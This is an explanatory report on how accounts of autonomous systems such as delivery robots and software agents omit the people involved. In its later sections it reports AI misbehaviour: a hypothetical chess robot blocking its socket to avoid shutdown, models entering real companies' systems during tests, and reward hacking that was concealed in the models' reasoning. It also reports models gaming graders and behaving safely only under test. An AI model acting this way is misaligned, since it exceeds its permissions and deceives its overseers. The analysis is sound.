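# How analyses of autonomous systems in operation leave out the people involved

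## What is an autonomous system in operation, and who are the people in it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its course of action while it is running, with little or no human intervention. Examples include robotaxis, pavement delivery robots and software agents, which are AI models with tools that let them act, such as by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. Some people decided to put the system to work, some watch or repair it, and a great many have to share a street with it or receive its messages. Engineers, regulators and journalists tend to focus on what the machine does when they describe such systems.

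### The machine and the system around it

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. It also describes the boundary as blurry. For instance, a robot may plan its own path while a person elsewhere picks the destination.

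Running without people is not enough to make a system autonomous, though, since a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers does that too. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) use this example to introduce the question of when a program's actions are determined. The programmer fixed every step of the prime-number printer when writing it. If a program instead connects to a server and buys shares in the best company on offer, its actions depend on data that arrive only once it is running.

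Design time is when people build and program a system, and run time is when it is operating. Run-time autonomy is the degree to which the machine's actions are determined at run time without a person stepping in. A garden sprinkler with a humidity sensor has more of it than a sprinkler on a timer, which its owner must switch off after rain.

Johnson and Verdicchio also distinguish two meanings of "system". The computational artefact is the program, the computer, and any sensors and actuators (the parts that move). The sociotechnical system is the artefact together with the people, roles and institutions that make it work. For example, a thermostat is an artefact, while a heated office building also includes whoever decided where the controls go and whoever sets the temperature. The idea dates back to at least 1951. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner,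 2026) cites work from that year in a research tradition that explains workplace results by social as well as technical organisation.

A system's deployment context is the place, organisation, rules and people surrounding its use. Context matters because, as Yasseri and colleagues point out, people adapt, resist and repurpose a technology once they have it, often in ways its designers did not intend.

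### Who the people are

This report uses "human agent" to mean a person whose decisions shape what a system does or means, or who is affected by it. Designers come first, and their choices limit everyone else's. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner cannot climb a wall because its designers did not give it the parts to do so. Six other roles come after the designers.

| Role | What they can change | When |
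|---|---|---|
| People who decide to deploy (managers, officials, lawmakers) | Whether the system runs at all, where, and under which rules | Before the first run, and whenever they review the decision |
| Configurers | Goals, instructions, permissions and limits | Before a run or between runs |
| Supervisors | The course of a running system, which they can correct or stop | During a run, if they notice in time |
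| Remote assistants | A single decision, or a part of the task that they take over from elsewhere | During a run, often after a call for help |
| Maintainers | Charge, repairs, software and maps | Mostly between runs, or after a breakdown |
| Affected persons | Little by right; in practice they make way, get in the way, help or complain | During a run and afterwards |

The roles overlap, and one person may hold several of them in an hour. Supervisors and remote assistants are easy to confuse because they may sit at the same desk, but a supervisor's duty is to watch the system, while a remote assistant's is to answer requests for help.

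### A delivery robot's day

For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks in two districts of Seoul, walking alongside delivery robots and interviewing the people around them. Their fieldwork makes it possible to follow a robot from morning to evening. Some rules and figures come from the fleet of Woowa Brothers, the company behind the South Korean food-delivery platform Baemin. That fleet may not work exactly like the robots Cheon and Shin followed.

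South Korean safety rules limit a pavement robot that weighs more than 100 kilograms to 10 kilometres per hour and allow a lighter one up to 15, according to the Korean reporter 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*. Woowa Brothers' designers replaced their robot's plastic shell with a light foam. The new model weighs 8 percent less, which brings it below 100 kilograms, as Ko (2026) reports in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*. When the robot passes a pedestrian at full speed, lawmakers and designers have influenced that speed as much as the robot's own computation has. Officials were involved too, because the districts that Cheon and Shin studied ran their robots under a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme of exemptions from traffic and privacy laws that would otherwise have kept the machines off the pavement.

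In the morning, field operators set up the delivery robots and drive them by hand to their waiting places. When a customer orders, a café worker acknowledges the alert, enters a preparation time, carries the food outside and loads it into the robot. This is more work for the café than a motorcycle courier would require. If the order does not fit in one robot, the staff split it and call a second through an "SOS" function in the app. Some owners refuse robot orders at the busiest hours.

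Cheon and Shin saw pedestrians on the pavement step aside, slow down or change direction while the robot kept its course. The robot honked or played a recorded request to pass when a person blocked its path, but steered silently around dogs and boxes, because someone had designed it to treat them differently. A driver who knew the lunchtime pattern moved a cart aside for two robots that came through together. A parked bicycle could hold up a robot until someone moved the bicycle. At some crossings the lights changed too fast for the robot to get across, so whoever timed the signals is also involved.

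How people behaved around the machines depended on the district. In the central business district, office workers looking at their phones nearly collided with them. In the slower, more residential district, families stopped to look, and some people touched the sensors or playfully stood in the way.

A field operator in ordinary clothes walked behind the robot, carrying a phone and a controller to adjust its route or speed. At the drop-off, the operator hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer had trouble collecting the order. At five o'clock, the operators took the robots back to charge. They also photographed the dashboards, which showed details such as the distance travelled.

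Some of the people involved never touch the robot or encounter it only by chance. The delivery riders whom Cheon and Shin interviewed did not regard it as a competitor, but a food courier in Los Angeles told The Spokesman-Review that she had already noticed an effect on her work. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites a study from Estonia in which passers-by freed robots stuck in snow. The researchers in that study asked whether a delivery company should benefit from such free labour. The paper also warns that the robots can become obstacles for people with mobility disabilities, who cannot easily move out of the way.

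### What the machine's log would record

Suppose the only record of one delivery was a log of the machine's own actions. Its entries could all be accurate and read roughly like this: lid open, lid closed, route started, obstacle ahead, horn, path clear, stationary for four minutes, path clear, arrived, lid open, lid closed.

The log records the lid but not the café worker. It records "path clear" both for the pedestrian who stepped aside and for the stranger who lifted a bicycle out of the way. If the field operator changed the route, the log may show the new route but not who chose it, unless the engineers decided in advance to mark manual commands.

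Companies count some of this help. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports Woowa Brothers' figures for its fleet of more than 20 robots. Despite the headline, 99.2 percent is a share of the distance travelled, and the share of journeys could be very different. On a two-kilometre trip, the remaining 0.8 percent is 16 metres, about the width of a large road. The figure is therefore consistent with every robot needing help at one crossing per trip, or with most trips needing no help and a few needing a lot. The fleet drives roughly 7,000 kilometres a month, so a person is involved in about 56 of those kilometres. The figure leaves out any help a robot gets while standing still, because that adds no distance.

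Lee also reports, more informatively, that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. This suggests that the robots need less help than they did, but without the starting value, readers can't work out how often a person still steps in. The figure also covers only remote interventions, so it leaves out the stranger with the bicycle.

The platforms in Cheon and Shin's study logged how promptly shops responded and how often shops caused delays, so the café worker does appear in their data, but only as a source of lateness.

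### In the loop, on the loop, on call

The earliest robots were often teleoperated, meaning that a technician drove them from a distance. As robots became more capable, the field moved on to supervisory control, in which the machine handles the moment-to-moment work while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when something goes wrong. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces this shift.

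A person in the loop approves each action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop watches while the machine acts, and may step in. The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, a machine with someone in the loop doesn't act, while a machine with someone on the loop goes ahead. The technical change needed to put someone in the loop can be small, as Johnson and Verdicchio's share-buying program shows. When two companies tie for best, the programmers can have the program message its user and wait for an answer, or take the first name in the alphabet. In the version that waits, the user is in the loop only for that decision.

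Everyday usage is looser than the definitions above. *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) applies "human-in-the-loop" to remote pilots who monitor camera feeds and take control at places such as busy intersections. By those definitions, the pilots are on the loop most of the time and teleoperating when they take control.

Baemin's present arrangement fits neither phrase well. One operator could at first oversee two or three robots, and can now oversee more than 20. The company attributes its gains to a change in remote monitoring. Operators used to be on the loop, watching every robot continuously. They are now on call, and the monitoring system gives them a task only when a robot needs intervention. This saves a lot of labour, but it means somebody or something else has to notice the trouble first.

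### Levels of autonomy

Engineers and regulators often grade such arrangements on a scale. The best known is the six-grade scale for road vehicles from SAE International, a standards body. Fisher and colleagues adapt it into seven levels that apply to many kinds of machines. At the lowest level, the operator is responsible for every task. Under "low" autonomy, the machine does straightforward tasks alone. Under assistance, the operator keeps some control or must be ready to take it back. Under partial autonomy, the machine has full control, but the operator must monitor it and be ready to intervene at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away during specified tasks but must respond to a request. High autonomy lets the operator leave the machine alone in some circumstances, such as within a certain area, and full autonomy never requires human intervention.

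Most of these definitions are about the operator's duties, but people usually quote the level as a property of the machine, which some critics object to. Baemin's change in monitoring looks like a step from partial to conditional autonomy, and the company could achieve much of it by reorganising its control room.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope, the range of things the machine does by itself. Widening the scope can lower the level, because a machine with a narrow job can more easily do all of it alone. Baemin's robots bring orders to the ground floor of a building, where customers come down to collect them. Baemin's operator, Woowa Brothers, is now looking at having the robots ride lifts and deliver to doorsteps. If it adds these tasks, the robots will do more, but they may well need more help for a while.

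### Taking the part for the whole

People often mistake a description of the machine's run-time behaviour for a description of the whole sociotechnical system. The claim at issue is that this mistake leads to errors about capability, risk and responsibility. Johnson and Verdicchio call the underlying oversight "sociotechnical blindness". We need evidence to determine how common such errors are and how much harm they do, and for some purposes an engineer is right to study the machine alone.

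The delivery robot shows how people could misjudge both capability and risk. A city that based its staffing on "99.2 percent of journeys" might hire too few people to keep the robots moving. Pedestrians stepping aside may be much of the reason the robots have had few collisions. If so, that record would be a poor guide to the risk on a pavement outside a hospital, where people may be less able to move out of the way.

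A robot's log can leave out people who share responsibility for a delay. Suppose a lunch arrives late and the log shows that the robot waited ten minutes at the café with its lid shut. The café's staff may have missed the order because they had to check the robot app separately from their own sales system. Shops in Cheon and Shin's study had to do this, and one owner said it was easy to miss something in busy hours. The log would not show that someone had left the two systems unconnected long before the order came in, so a person reading only the log would probably conclude that the café was slow.

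## What is lost when autonomy is defined by what the machine does at run time?

Many definitions of machine autonomy cover only what the machine does at run time. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio accept such a definition for machines but object when people infer from it that an autonomous machine has interests of its own and that nobody made it the way it is. Their argument starts with very simple programs and concludes that designers control what their machines do. The early steps hold up well, but the conclusion fits badly with how software agents behaved in 2026.

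### From a share-buying program to a definition

People build machines to hand tasks over to them. Every computer program is automatic in that sense, so automation can't distinguish the autonomous ones. The absence of human intervention can't either, as the prime-number printer showed. The share-buying program differs from the printer in that it determines its course of action only at run time.

Johnson and Verdicchio use the tie between two equally good companies to isolate the human contribution. One version asks its user what to do, and the other applies a built-in rule. Both settle the tie at run time, but the second does so without a person, which makes it more autonomous. Instead of using alphabetical order, the rule could equally pick the oldest company, the newest, or one at random.

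Under the resulting definition, an artefact is autonomous if its course of action takes shape at run time, without human intervention, and on the basis of conditions in the environment. The printer works without human intervention but does not meet the other two conditions. The program that asks its user meets those two, but it needs human intervention whenever there is a tie.

Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, and for Johnson and Verdicchio it also grows with the range of things an artefact can do. The sprinkler with the humidity sensor would be more autonomous if it had wheels and arms and could visit all the gardens in the area, test the soil and fetch water where needed. Fisher and colleagues would call this a wider scope and distinguish it from the level of autonomy, whereas Johnson and Verdicchio put both on one scale.

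The definition measures how little people do during the run, which is a poor guide to how much they determined the result. In the tie-breaking example, a designer decided, perhaps months before the program ran, that alphabetical order would do. Because of that decision, an investor now owns shares in one company and not the other. The definition correctly counts no intervention at run time, but it leaves out the designer's decision.

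### Why the watering robot is hard to predict

Suppose the owners of the watering robot look out of the window and it isn't there. They can infer that it is in somebody else's garden, but they can't tell whose. They bought the robot so that they could stop paying attention, and once they stop, they no longer know what input it is getting. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore expect autonomous artefacts to be unpredictable, and they attribute this to what people don't know.

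What people need to know to predict the share-buying program's choice depends on how the program makes it. Anyone who applied the program's criteria to the same market data could predict which company it would choose. But the program could also break ties with a number from 0 to 9, buying from the first company on 0 to 4 and from the second on 5 to 9. If a formula generates the number from the computer's clock, a forecaster also needs the formula and the millisecond at which it started. If the number comes from a device that records which way single photons go at a half-mirror, no human can predict it.

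Johnson and Verdicchio identify two limits on this unpredictability. Designers choose the sensors, so they decide what kinds of event can affect the machine. They also choose the moving parts and write the operations that drive them, which limits how the machine can respond. Nobody knows where a Roomba vacuum cleaner will turn next, but it clearly won't fly. Someone who read its code and found no operation for computing the square root of 2 could be sure that the Roomba would never compute that number.

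They argue that learning does not remove these limits. A future Roomba might learn from its owner's complaints to leave Lego on the floor, but it would still be a floor cleaner. The hardest example for their argument is a chatbot that Microsoft took offline after it picked up racial slurs from Twitter users and began tweeting them. They reply that only the content of the tweets was unpredictable, since the bot never learned to do something else, such as use internet banking, and that better testing or closer monitoring might have prevented the slurs.

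This is true, but a limit on behaviour is reassuring only if people find everything it allows acceptable. Nearly everything a Roomba can do is harmless, but the Twitter bot did harm through its tweets without ever exceeding its limits.

### Two charges and a remedy

Johnson and Verdicchio's first criticism is that people confuse two kinds of autonomy. An autonomous person can decide, choose and act, which is why we expect people to follow rules and keep promises. The watering robot's autonomy consists of sensor readings and some code. But people who hear that a machine has autonomy tend to assume it has something like human autonomy, including interests of its own, and conclude that programming won't be enough to control it.

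The second charge is sociotechnical blindness. Somebody has to fund the research, choose the parameters, connect the hardware, decide where to use the result, and arrange for people to launch, monitor and maintain it. A forecast that goes straight from today's programs to a future superintelligence leaves out all of these decisions. In a companion paper, *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio compare such forecasts to imagining a stock exchange where trading programs keep running after people have stopped wanting money and there are no companies behind the shares.

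Their remedy is to reserve "AI system" for the whole sociotechnical system and never use it for the computational artefact alone. A military drone that selects its own targets, considered as an artefact, may have a great deal of run-time autonomy. But people still decide whether to launch it, what input to give it first and when to call it back, and a strike counts as an act of war because governments treat it as one. Keeping the two terms separate lets a reader accept that the drone chooses targets by itself and still ask who sent it.

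*AI Anxiety* concludes that fear about AI is justified and should be directed at the people who invest in the technology, design it and decide when it has been tested enough.

### The dispute over the chess robot

Johnson and Verdicchio's main example of both mistakes is a chess robot imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) supposes that the robot is rational in the economist's sense, meaning that it picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). Its utility function rewards only winning chess games. The robot can't win if someone unplugs it, so it favours actions that keep it plugged in. By the same reasoning, it favours getting more computing power and money, which in Omohundro's telling leads it to break into computers and rob banks.

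Invented numbers can illustrate the first step. Suppose the robot would win 1,000 more games if left on and none after being unplugged, and an engineer has a 50% chance of unplugging it. If it keeps playing, its expected total is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 wins. If it first blocks the socket, it gives up ten wins but cuts the chance of being unplugged to 1%, so its expected total is 0.99 × 990, or about 980. The robot therefore blocks the socket, although nobody gave it a rule about self-protection. If the designers had included a penalty of 2,000 wins for obstructing a person, it would have kept playing without blocking the socket.

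Johnson and Verdicchio first object to the language, because self-protection is something living things have. Attributing it to a robot is a metaphor for behaviour that people would have to produce through instructions, at least with present technology. Their more practical objection is that a robot built for chess moves pieces on a board. To harm anyone, it would need sensors that locate a human body, an arm that can hold a weapon, and software to control the arm. "Who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" they ask in *AI Anxiety*. They add that Omohundro's robot would need a radically different kind of computing, and that nobody knows whether such computing is possible.

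*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) answers earlier critics' charge of anthropomorphism by arguing that the same logic applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. Committees, for example, find reasons to keep meeting, though nobody thinks they have a survival instinct like an animal's.

Omohundro also takes designers into account. In the abstract of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), the paper Johnson and Verdicchio criticize, he predicts that autonomous systems will behave harmfully "unless they are very carefully designed". He describes the drives as tendencies that operate unless something explicitly contradicts them, and he asks for cooperative goals and for laws. Johnson and Verdicchio overstate their case when they write as if he had omitted the robot's makers. They have better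 grounds to object to his prose, which at one point likens the robot to a paranoid sociopath.

Omohundro argues that a machine will tend to resist being switched off if it plans over a wide range of actions, ranks them by one simple score and can represent its own shutdown. Johnson and Verdicchio mostly deny that chess robots, or any machines of 2017, meet these conditions. Both can be right, in which case how much Omohundro's argument matters depends on how wide a range of actions people give their machines.

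The same paper also criticizes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who imagined a machine told to make all people happy that might do so by lobotomy, or by surgery that fixes a permanent smile. Johnson and Verdicchio question whether a machine could reach a goal set by people in a way those people did not foresee. They again ask what limbs the machine would have and who wrote the commands for them. Whether machines can reach goals in unforeseen ways has since become an empirical question.

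### Managing alone and being left alone

A definition based on run-time behaviour also leaves out how well the machine does its job. The share-buying program that picks alphabetically is independent of its user, but that doesn't make it any better at choosing shares. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Designers can give a machine too much of either relative to the other, and high levels of both create a different problem even when they are well balanced.

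| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people leave the machine alone with work it can't do | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do or direct much of the work | Under-reliance: people hold back a machine that could manage |

The early Mars rovers belong in the bottom right. They could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Because a mistake would have been so expensive, NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them. A rover's log would have shown little run-time autonomy because of a decision about risk made on Earth.

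This distinction leads Bradshaw and colleagues to reject levels of autonomy, siding with a 2012 task force of the US Defense Science Board that advised the Department of Defense to stop debating the definitions. A mission consists of many functions that run at the same time, each with its own division of work between people and machines. Baemin's delivery robot steers itself along the pavement, depends on a café worker to load it and may need a remote operator at a crossing, so a single level would misdescribe part of its operation. Levels also can't be ranked reliably, since one machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation. Competence depends on the setting too. A home thermostat works well by itself indoors, but wouldn't outdoors in Antarctica. The criticism is weaker when a level states a duty, because someone in a partly automated car needs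 to know whether she may look away from the road.

The seven myths in the title overlap a good deal. Two are that autonomy is one-dimensional and that it comes in useful levels. A third is that autonomy is a "widget", a component that can be added to a machine, when it is a relation between a machine, a piece of work and a situation. The other four are that "autonomous systems" really are autonomous, that full autonomy would end the need to collaborate with people, that machines simply replace or multiply human ability, and that full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

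The sixth of these, which researchers call the substitution myth, matters most for anyone counting people. It is the belief that when a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it is no longer involved. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that the person's work changes instead. Someone with a household robot sets its goals, monitors it and corrects it, which takes different skills from doing the housework. Efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce the workload either. Under what two of the field's researchers call the law of stretched systems, organisations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. Baemin fits this pattern, since it used its on-call monitoring to give each operator many more robots.

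*Seven Deadly Myths* is a short polemic with few measurements of its own. It accepts that minimising human involvement makes sense for some factory jobs. Its prediction that machines would remain narrow for the foreseeable future has held up poorly, since one software agent can now write code, browse the web and answer email. The claim about changing roles doesn't depend on that prediction, and researchers can test the claim by observing what people do after the machine arrives.

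### Tools that come without a list of actions

Johnson and Verdicchio's second limit on unpredictability works well when designers can survey what the machine can do. A software agent often has a browser, an email account and a shell, which is a text interface for starting programs and handling files. A standard keyboard offers 95 printable characters, so there are about 2 × 10^59 possible 30-character command lines. Most are gibberish, but nobody has listed the ones that aren't. The square-root test also fails, because a software agent with no square-root operation in its code can write a program that computes square roots.

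Limits still exist. A software agent without a network connection can't send email, and one without a password may be unable to open an account. But people now set these limits by granting access to general-purpose tools, and they can't easily foresee everything a tool permits.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes OpenAI software agents that were supposed only to read the web but also posted to it. This comes close to acquiring a new kind of action, which Johnson and Verdicchio said the Twitter bot had not done. A defender of Johnson and Verdicchio could correctly answer that the action must have been available all along, but the people who set the task believed they had ruled it out.

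In other cases, people made the limits wider than they knew. According to LinkTek, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them that access. The models generally took the real systems for part of the exercise and carried on. None of the six incidents would have happened without the misconfiguration, but it is not a full account of what happened, because nobody had asked the models to enter an outside organisation's systems.

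Google's Gemini did something similar in a test in May 2026, reaching three real companies, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. An outside firm ran the test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google calls the episode mistaken identity, points out that the model stopped each time, and does not regard it as misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers intended. If Google is right, the error was about where the exercise ended. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute that kind of ignorance to people, but here the machine also lacked the information.

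### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that a robot can pull a trigger only if the command is somewhere in its software, and that either a programmer wrote it or it got there "indirectly by means of machine learning". Their argument depends heavily on the word "indirectly". They themselves describe an experiment in which Google trained robotic arms to open doors. The computers added small random changes to each movement and kept the versions that worked best. People wrote the rough guidance and decided what counted as success, but nobody wrote the movement that the arms ended up with.

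Language model training is similar in this respect. Developers score a model's attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score doesn't match what the developers intended, training rewards the wrong behaviour. Developers call the result reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

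Google reported such behaviour in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, write that in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading, although it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. They also describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for this small run, which was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the frequency of vocabulary associated with hacking fell by 61 percent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where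 the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

People built the run that produced this result, chose the penalty and let it affect the model's reasoning. The model became less open about its shortcuts, an outcome none of them had chosen.

*Why do models task game* tested several models and rejected the idea that reward hacking is only a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its "beliefs" about oversight and the grader's ability, and on whether partial success earned points. Johnson and Verdicchio warn about words like this, but here "beliefs" refers to something the researchers could measure, since changing the beliefs changed the behaviour, and it implies nothing about free will.

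The problem also doesn't seem to fade as models improve. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with deliberate loopholes, which models exploited more often as they became more capable. In one game, models learned to behave safely in conditions that looked like a test and unsafely elsewhere. These were laboratory set-ups designed to bring out such behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Anthropic has published transcripts of models covertly sabotaging research tasks in test scenarios, and warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully show why it acted.

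*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that holds up, developers can reduce cheating even though they can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

Learning also undermines the idea that unpredictability comes from not knowing the input. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler discusses an image classifier that had learned to tell cars from other things. Researchers altered a few pixels in pictures of cars, so slightly that people saw no difference, and the classifier stopped recognising the cars. The researchers knew the whole input and were still surprised. Wheeler draws on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who holds that a machine is more autonomous the more its own history has shaped the mechanisms that direct it. The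 run-time definition leaves out that history. Training happens after the designers have written the code and, usually, before the product is in use, so a division into design time and run time easily omits it, along with the people who choose the examples and the scores.

### Choosing the settings and controlling the behaviour

People choose a software agent's goals, tools, training and permissions, and different choices would often have produced different behaviour. But these choices do not necessarily give people control over how the agent uses what it is given. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore go further than the evidence supports when they say that public fear is misdirected because "the behaviour of computational artefacts is in the control of the humans" who design them.

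Someone can control an outcome without controlling all of its causes. Wheeler borrows an example in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a good footballer can place a free kick in a wind he has no power over because he allows for it. Developers who don't know what their training has produced are in the opposite position, since they supplied most of the causes but can't allow for the effects.

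Wheeler describes a fatal crash that involved both an engineering decision and a software error. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. With about a second left, it determined that the car had to brake hard, but it had no way to make the car do so. The engineers had left automatic emergency braking unavailable because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake erratically. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency system. A description of the car's run-time behaviour would include the misclassifications and the lack of emergency braking but leave out the engineers' reasons. The software's failure to classify her consistently, which nobody had intended, would be missing from an account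 of the engineers' decisions alone.

Johnson and Verdicchio come close to conceding this. *AI Anxiety* states that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control" and that this was already possible for some systems. On that reading, people ought to achieve control but may fail to. This view is easier to defend than the claim in *Reframing AI Discourse*, and it gives the public more reason to worry about the machines themselves. Their reply to the "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody can fairly answer for what a learning machine does, also relies on tracing the machine's behaviour back to its designers.

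### Are people always part of the system?

Johnson and Verdicchio insist that "humans are always part of the system". If this means only that someone once designed or launched the machine, it is true of everything people make, including bridges. They slip into this reading when they trace the chess robot's goal back through machines that designed other machines to a human being. No observation could count against such a claim, and it can't help a city work out how many remote assistants its robotaxis need. The Defense Science Board's statement that people supervise all machines "to some degree" has the same weakness, since the degree could be zero for hours at a time.

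Even the weak version of the claim is useful against the view that technology develops by itself. Someone who regards a robot takeover as inevitable has overlooked the investors and officials who could decide otherwise. The claim also has a definite meaning for actions that depend on institutions, since a program's message counts as a purchase of shares only because people recognise it as one. Physical effects, such as the bruise somebody gets when a delivery robot knocks them over, do not depend on such recognition.

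To make an informative claim about human involvement in a particular system, an analyst has to name a person, a decision and a time, and describe what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic's testers had set up the network correctly, those six runs could not have reached anybody. If no stranger had lifted the bicycle, the delivery robot would still have been waiting. The advantage of such claims is that they can turn out to be false. For example, a company might name a supervisor who never looked at the screen. The run would have gone the same way without the supervisor, so an analysis that credits the system with human supervision would be wrong about that run.

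## Why do analyses leave people out, and when is that justified?

Analysts can check whether a person affected the outcome only if their analysis includes people, and many analyses don't. Some analysts leave people out from habit or self-interest, but others do so for good scientific reasons. The same omission can be sensible in one study and misleading in another.

### How people drop out

Computer scientists learn early to describe a system as a black box, defined by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, place this lesson on the first day of a typical introductory course. This approach makes the artefact the natural unit of analysis, and AI researchers have mostly defined agents in the same way. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, compared six definitions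 from the 1990s that they considered exemplary. All six involve an agent's control over its own behaviour. Five treat agency purely as a property of the individual machine, and only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any obligation to others. A standard textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which describes a robotaxi well but leaves out the person who dispatched it.

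Engineers who do put people into their models may include them only as a source of trouble. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes research on robots that work among people, in which the equations may treat a human as an "un-modeled disturbance", like a gust of wind. For a self-driving car that changes lanes, engineers might plan around what other drivers will probably do and add a safety rule that takes over when somebody does something unexpected. Such a model can keep the car from hitting the other driver, but it can't show that drivers have learned to cut in front of cars that always give way.

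Researchers could choose a different unit of analysis. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes that the definition of a software agent should include its budget, its authority and how people oversee it. The paper argues for making this change now, while conventions are still forming.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, have a good reason to leave people out. Suppose one model solves 60 tasks with hints from an expert programmer, and another solves 55 with hints from a beginner. Nobody could tell which model is better, so benchmark designers remove the helper. The results can mislead readers who forget that condition. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic reported that its AI matched or beat skilled human operators at steps in drug design, such as choosing binding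 sites, "with no human assistance". A drug company would still need people to choose the disease and run the trials.

Sometimes analyses leave people out because the data doesn't show them. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, and its public API, the interface through which customers connect their own software to its models. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but through the API it sees separate tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a software agent, and can't reliably link them into sessions. If a customer's employee reads every email before it goes out, Anthropic may see only a software agent writing emails. It also can't tell whether a financial trade ordered by its model takes place. Privacy rules stop its researchers from inspecting the underlying records by hand, so a more thorough analysis would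 mean less privacy for the people in the data.

Companies can also profit from appearing to need no staff. An article in the New Statesman recalls a start-up that claimed AI powered its personal assistants. In 2016, Bloomberg found people spending 12 hours a day pretending to be its chatbots. A year later, the expenses company Expensify admitted that workers had transcribed receipts it claimed to process with "smartscan technology". The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes such concealment as a general tendency among technology companies. Robotaxi companies have also refused to disclose some details of their remote help. The motive in these cases is less clear than the concealment, but a plausible one is that a service looks cheaper to expand if it seems to run without staff.

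Companies have another reason to leave people out, which is to avoid blame. If the public accepts that an AI system acted by itself, its maker may have less to answer for. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which companies would use legal personhood for AI systems to avoid liability, but they doubt that the law will grant this status soon. A company can also gain from emphasizing a person's role, because it may prefer blaming a supervisor to admitting a defect in its product.

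Ordinary verbs can also leave people out without anyone intending it. "The system rejected the application" and "the bank told its system to reject anyone who scored below 600" could describe the same event, but the applicant can learn whom to complain to only from the second sentence. English speakers can use the passive voice to leave out the actor altogether. Timaite and Castelle contrast English with languages such as Samoan, which can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Anthropologists use these markers as clues to whom speakers regard as an agent.

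The choice of grammatical subject in a news headline can leave people out. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) presents the AI as the discoverer, while the article's picture description mentions researchers who prompted around 950 AI agents to search a DNA database. Both can be true, but someone who reads only the headline won't learn about the researchers.

### The framing trap

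Selbst and colleagues examined attempts to build "fair" machine learning, in which algorithms treat groups of people equally by some mathematical measure. They describe five abstraction traps, or errors caused by leaving out social context. The most important for autonomous systems is the framing trap, in which analysts fail to model the entire system that is supposed to meet a social standard.

The main example is a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing. Its developers may guarantee that, with certain thresholds, treatment will differ between racial groups by no more than a given percentage. But a judge decides who is released, and judges follow such recommendations inconsistently.

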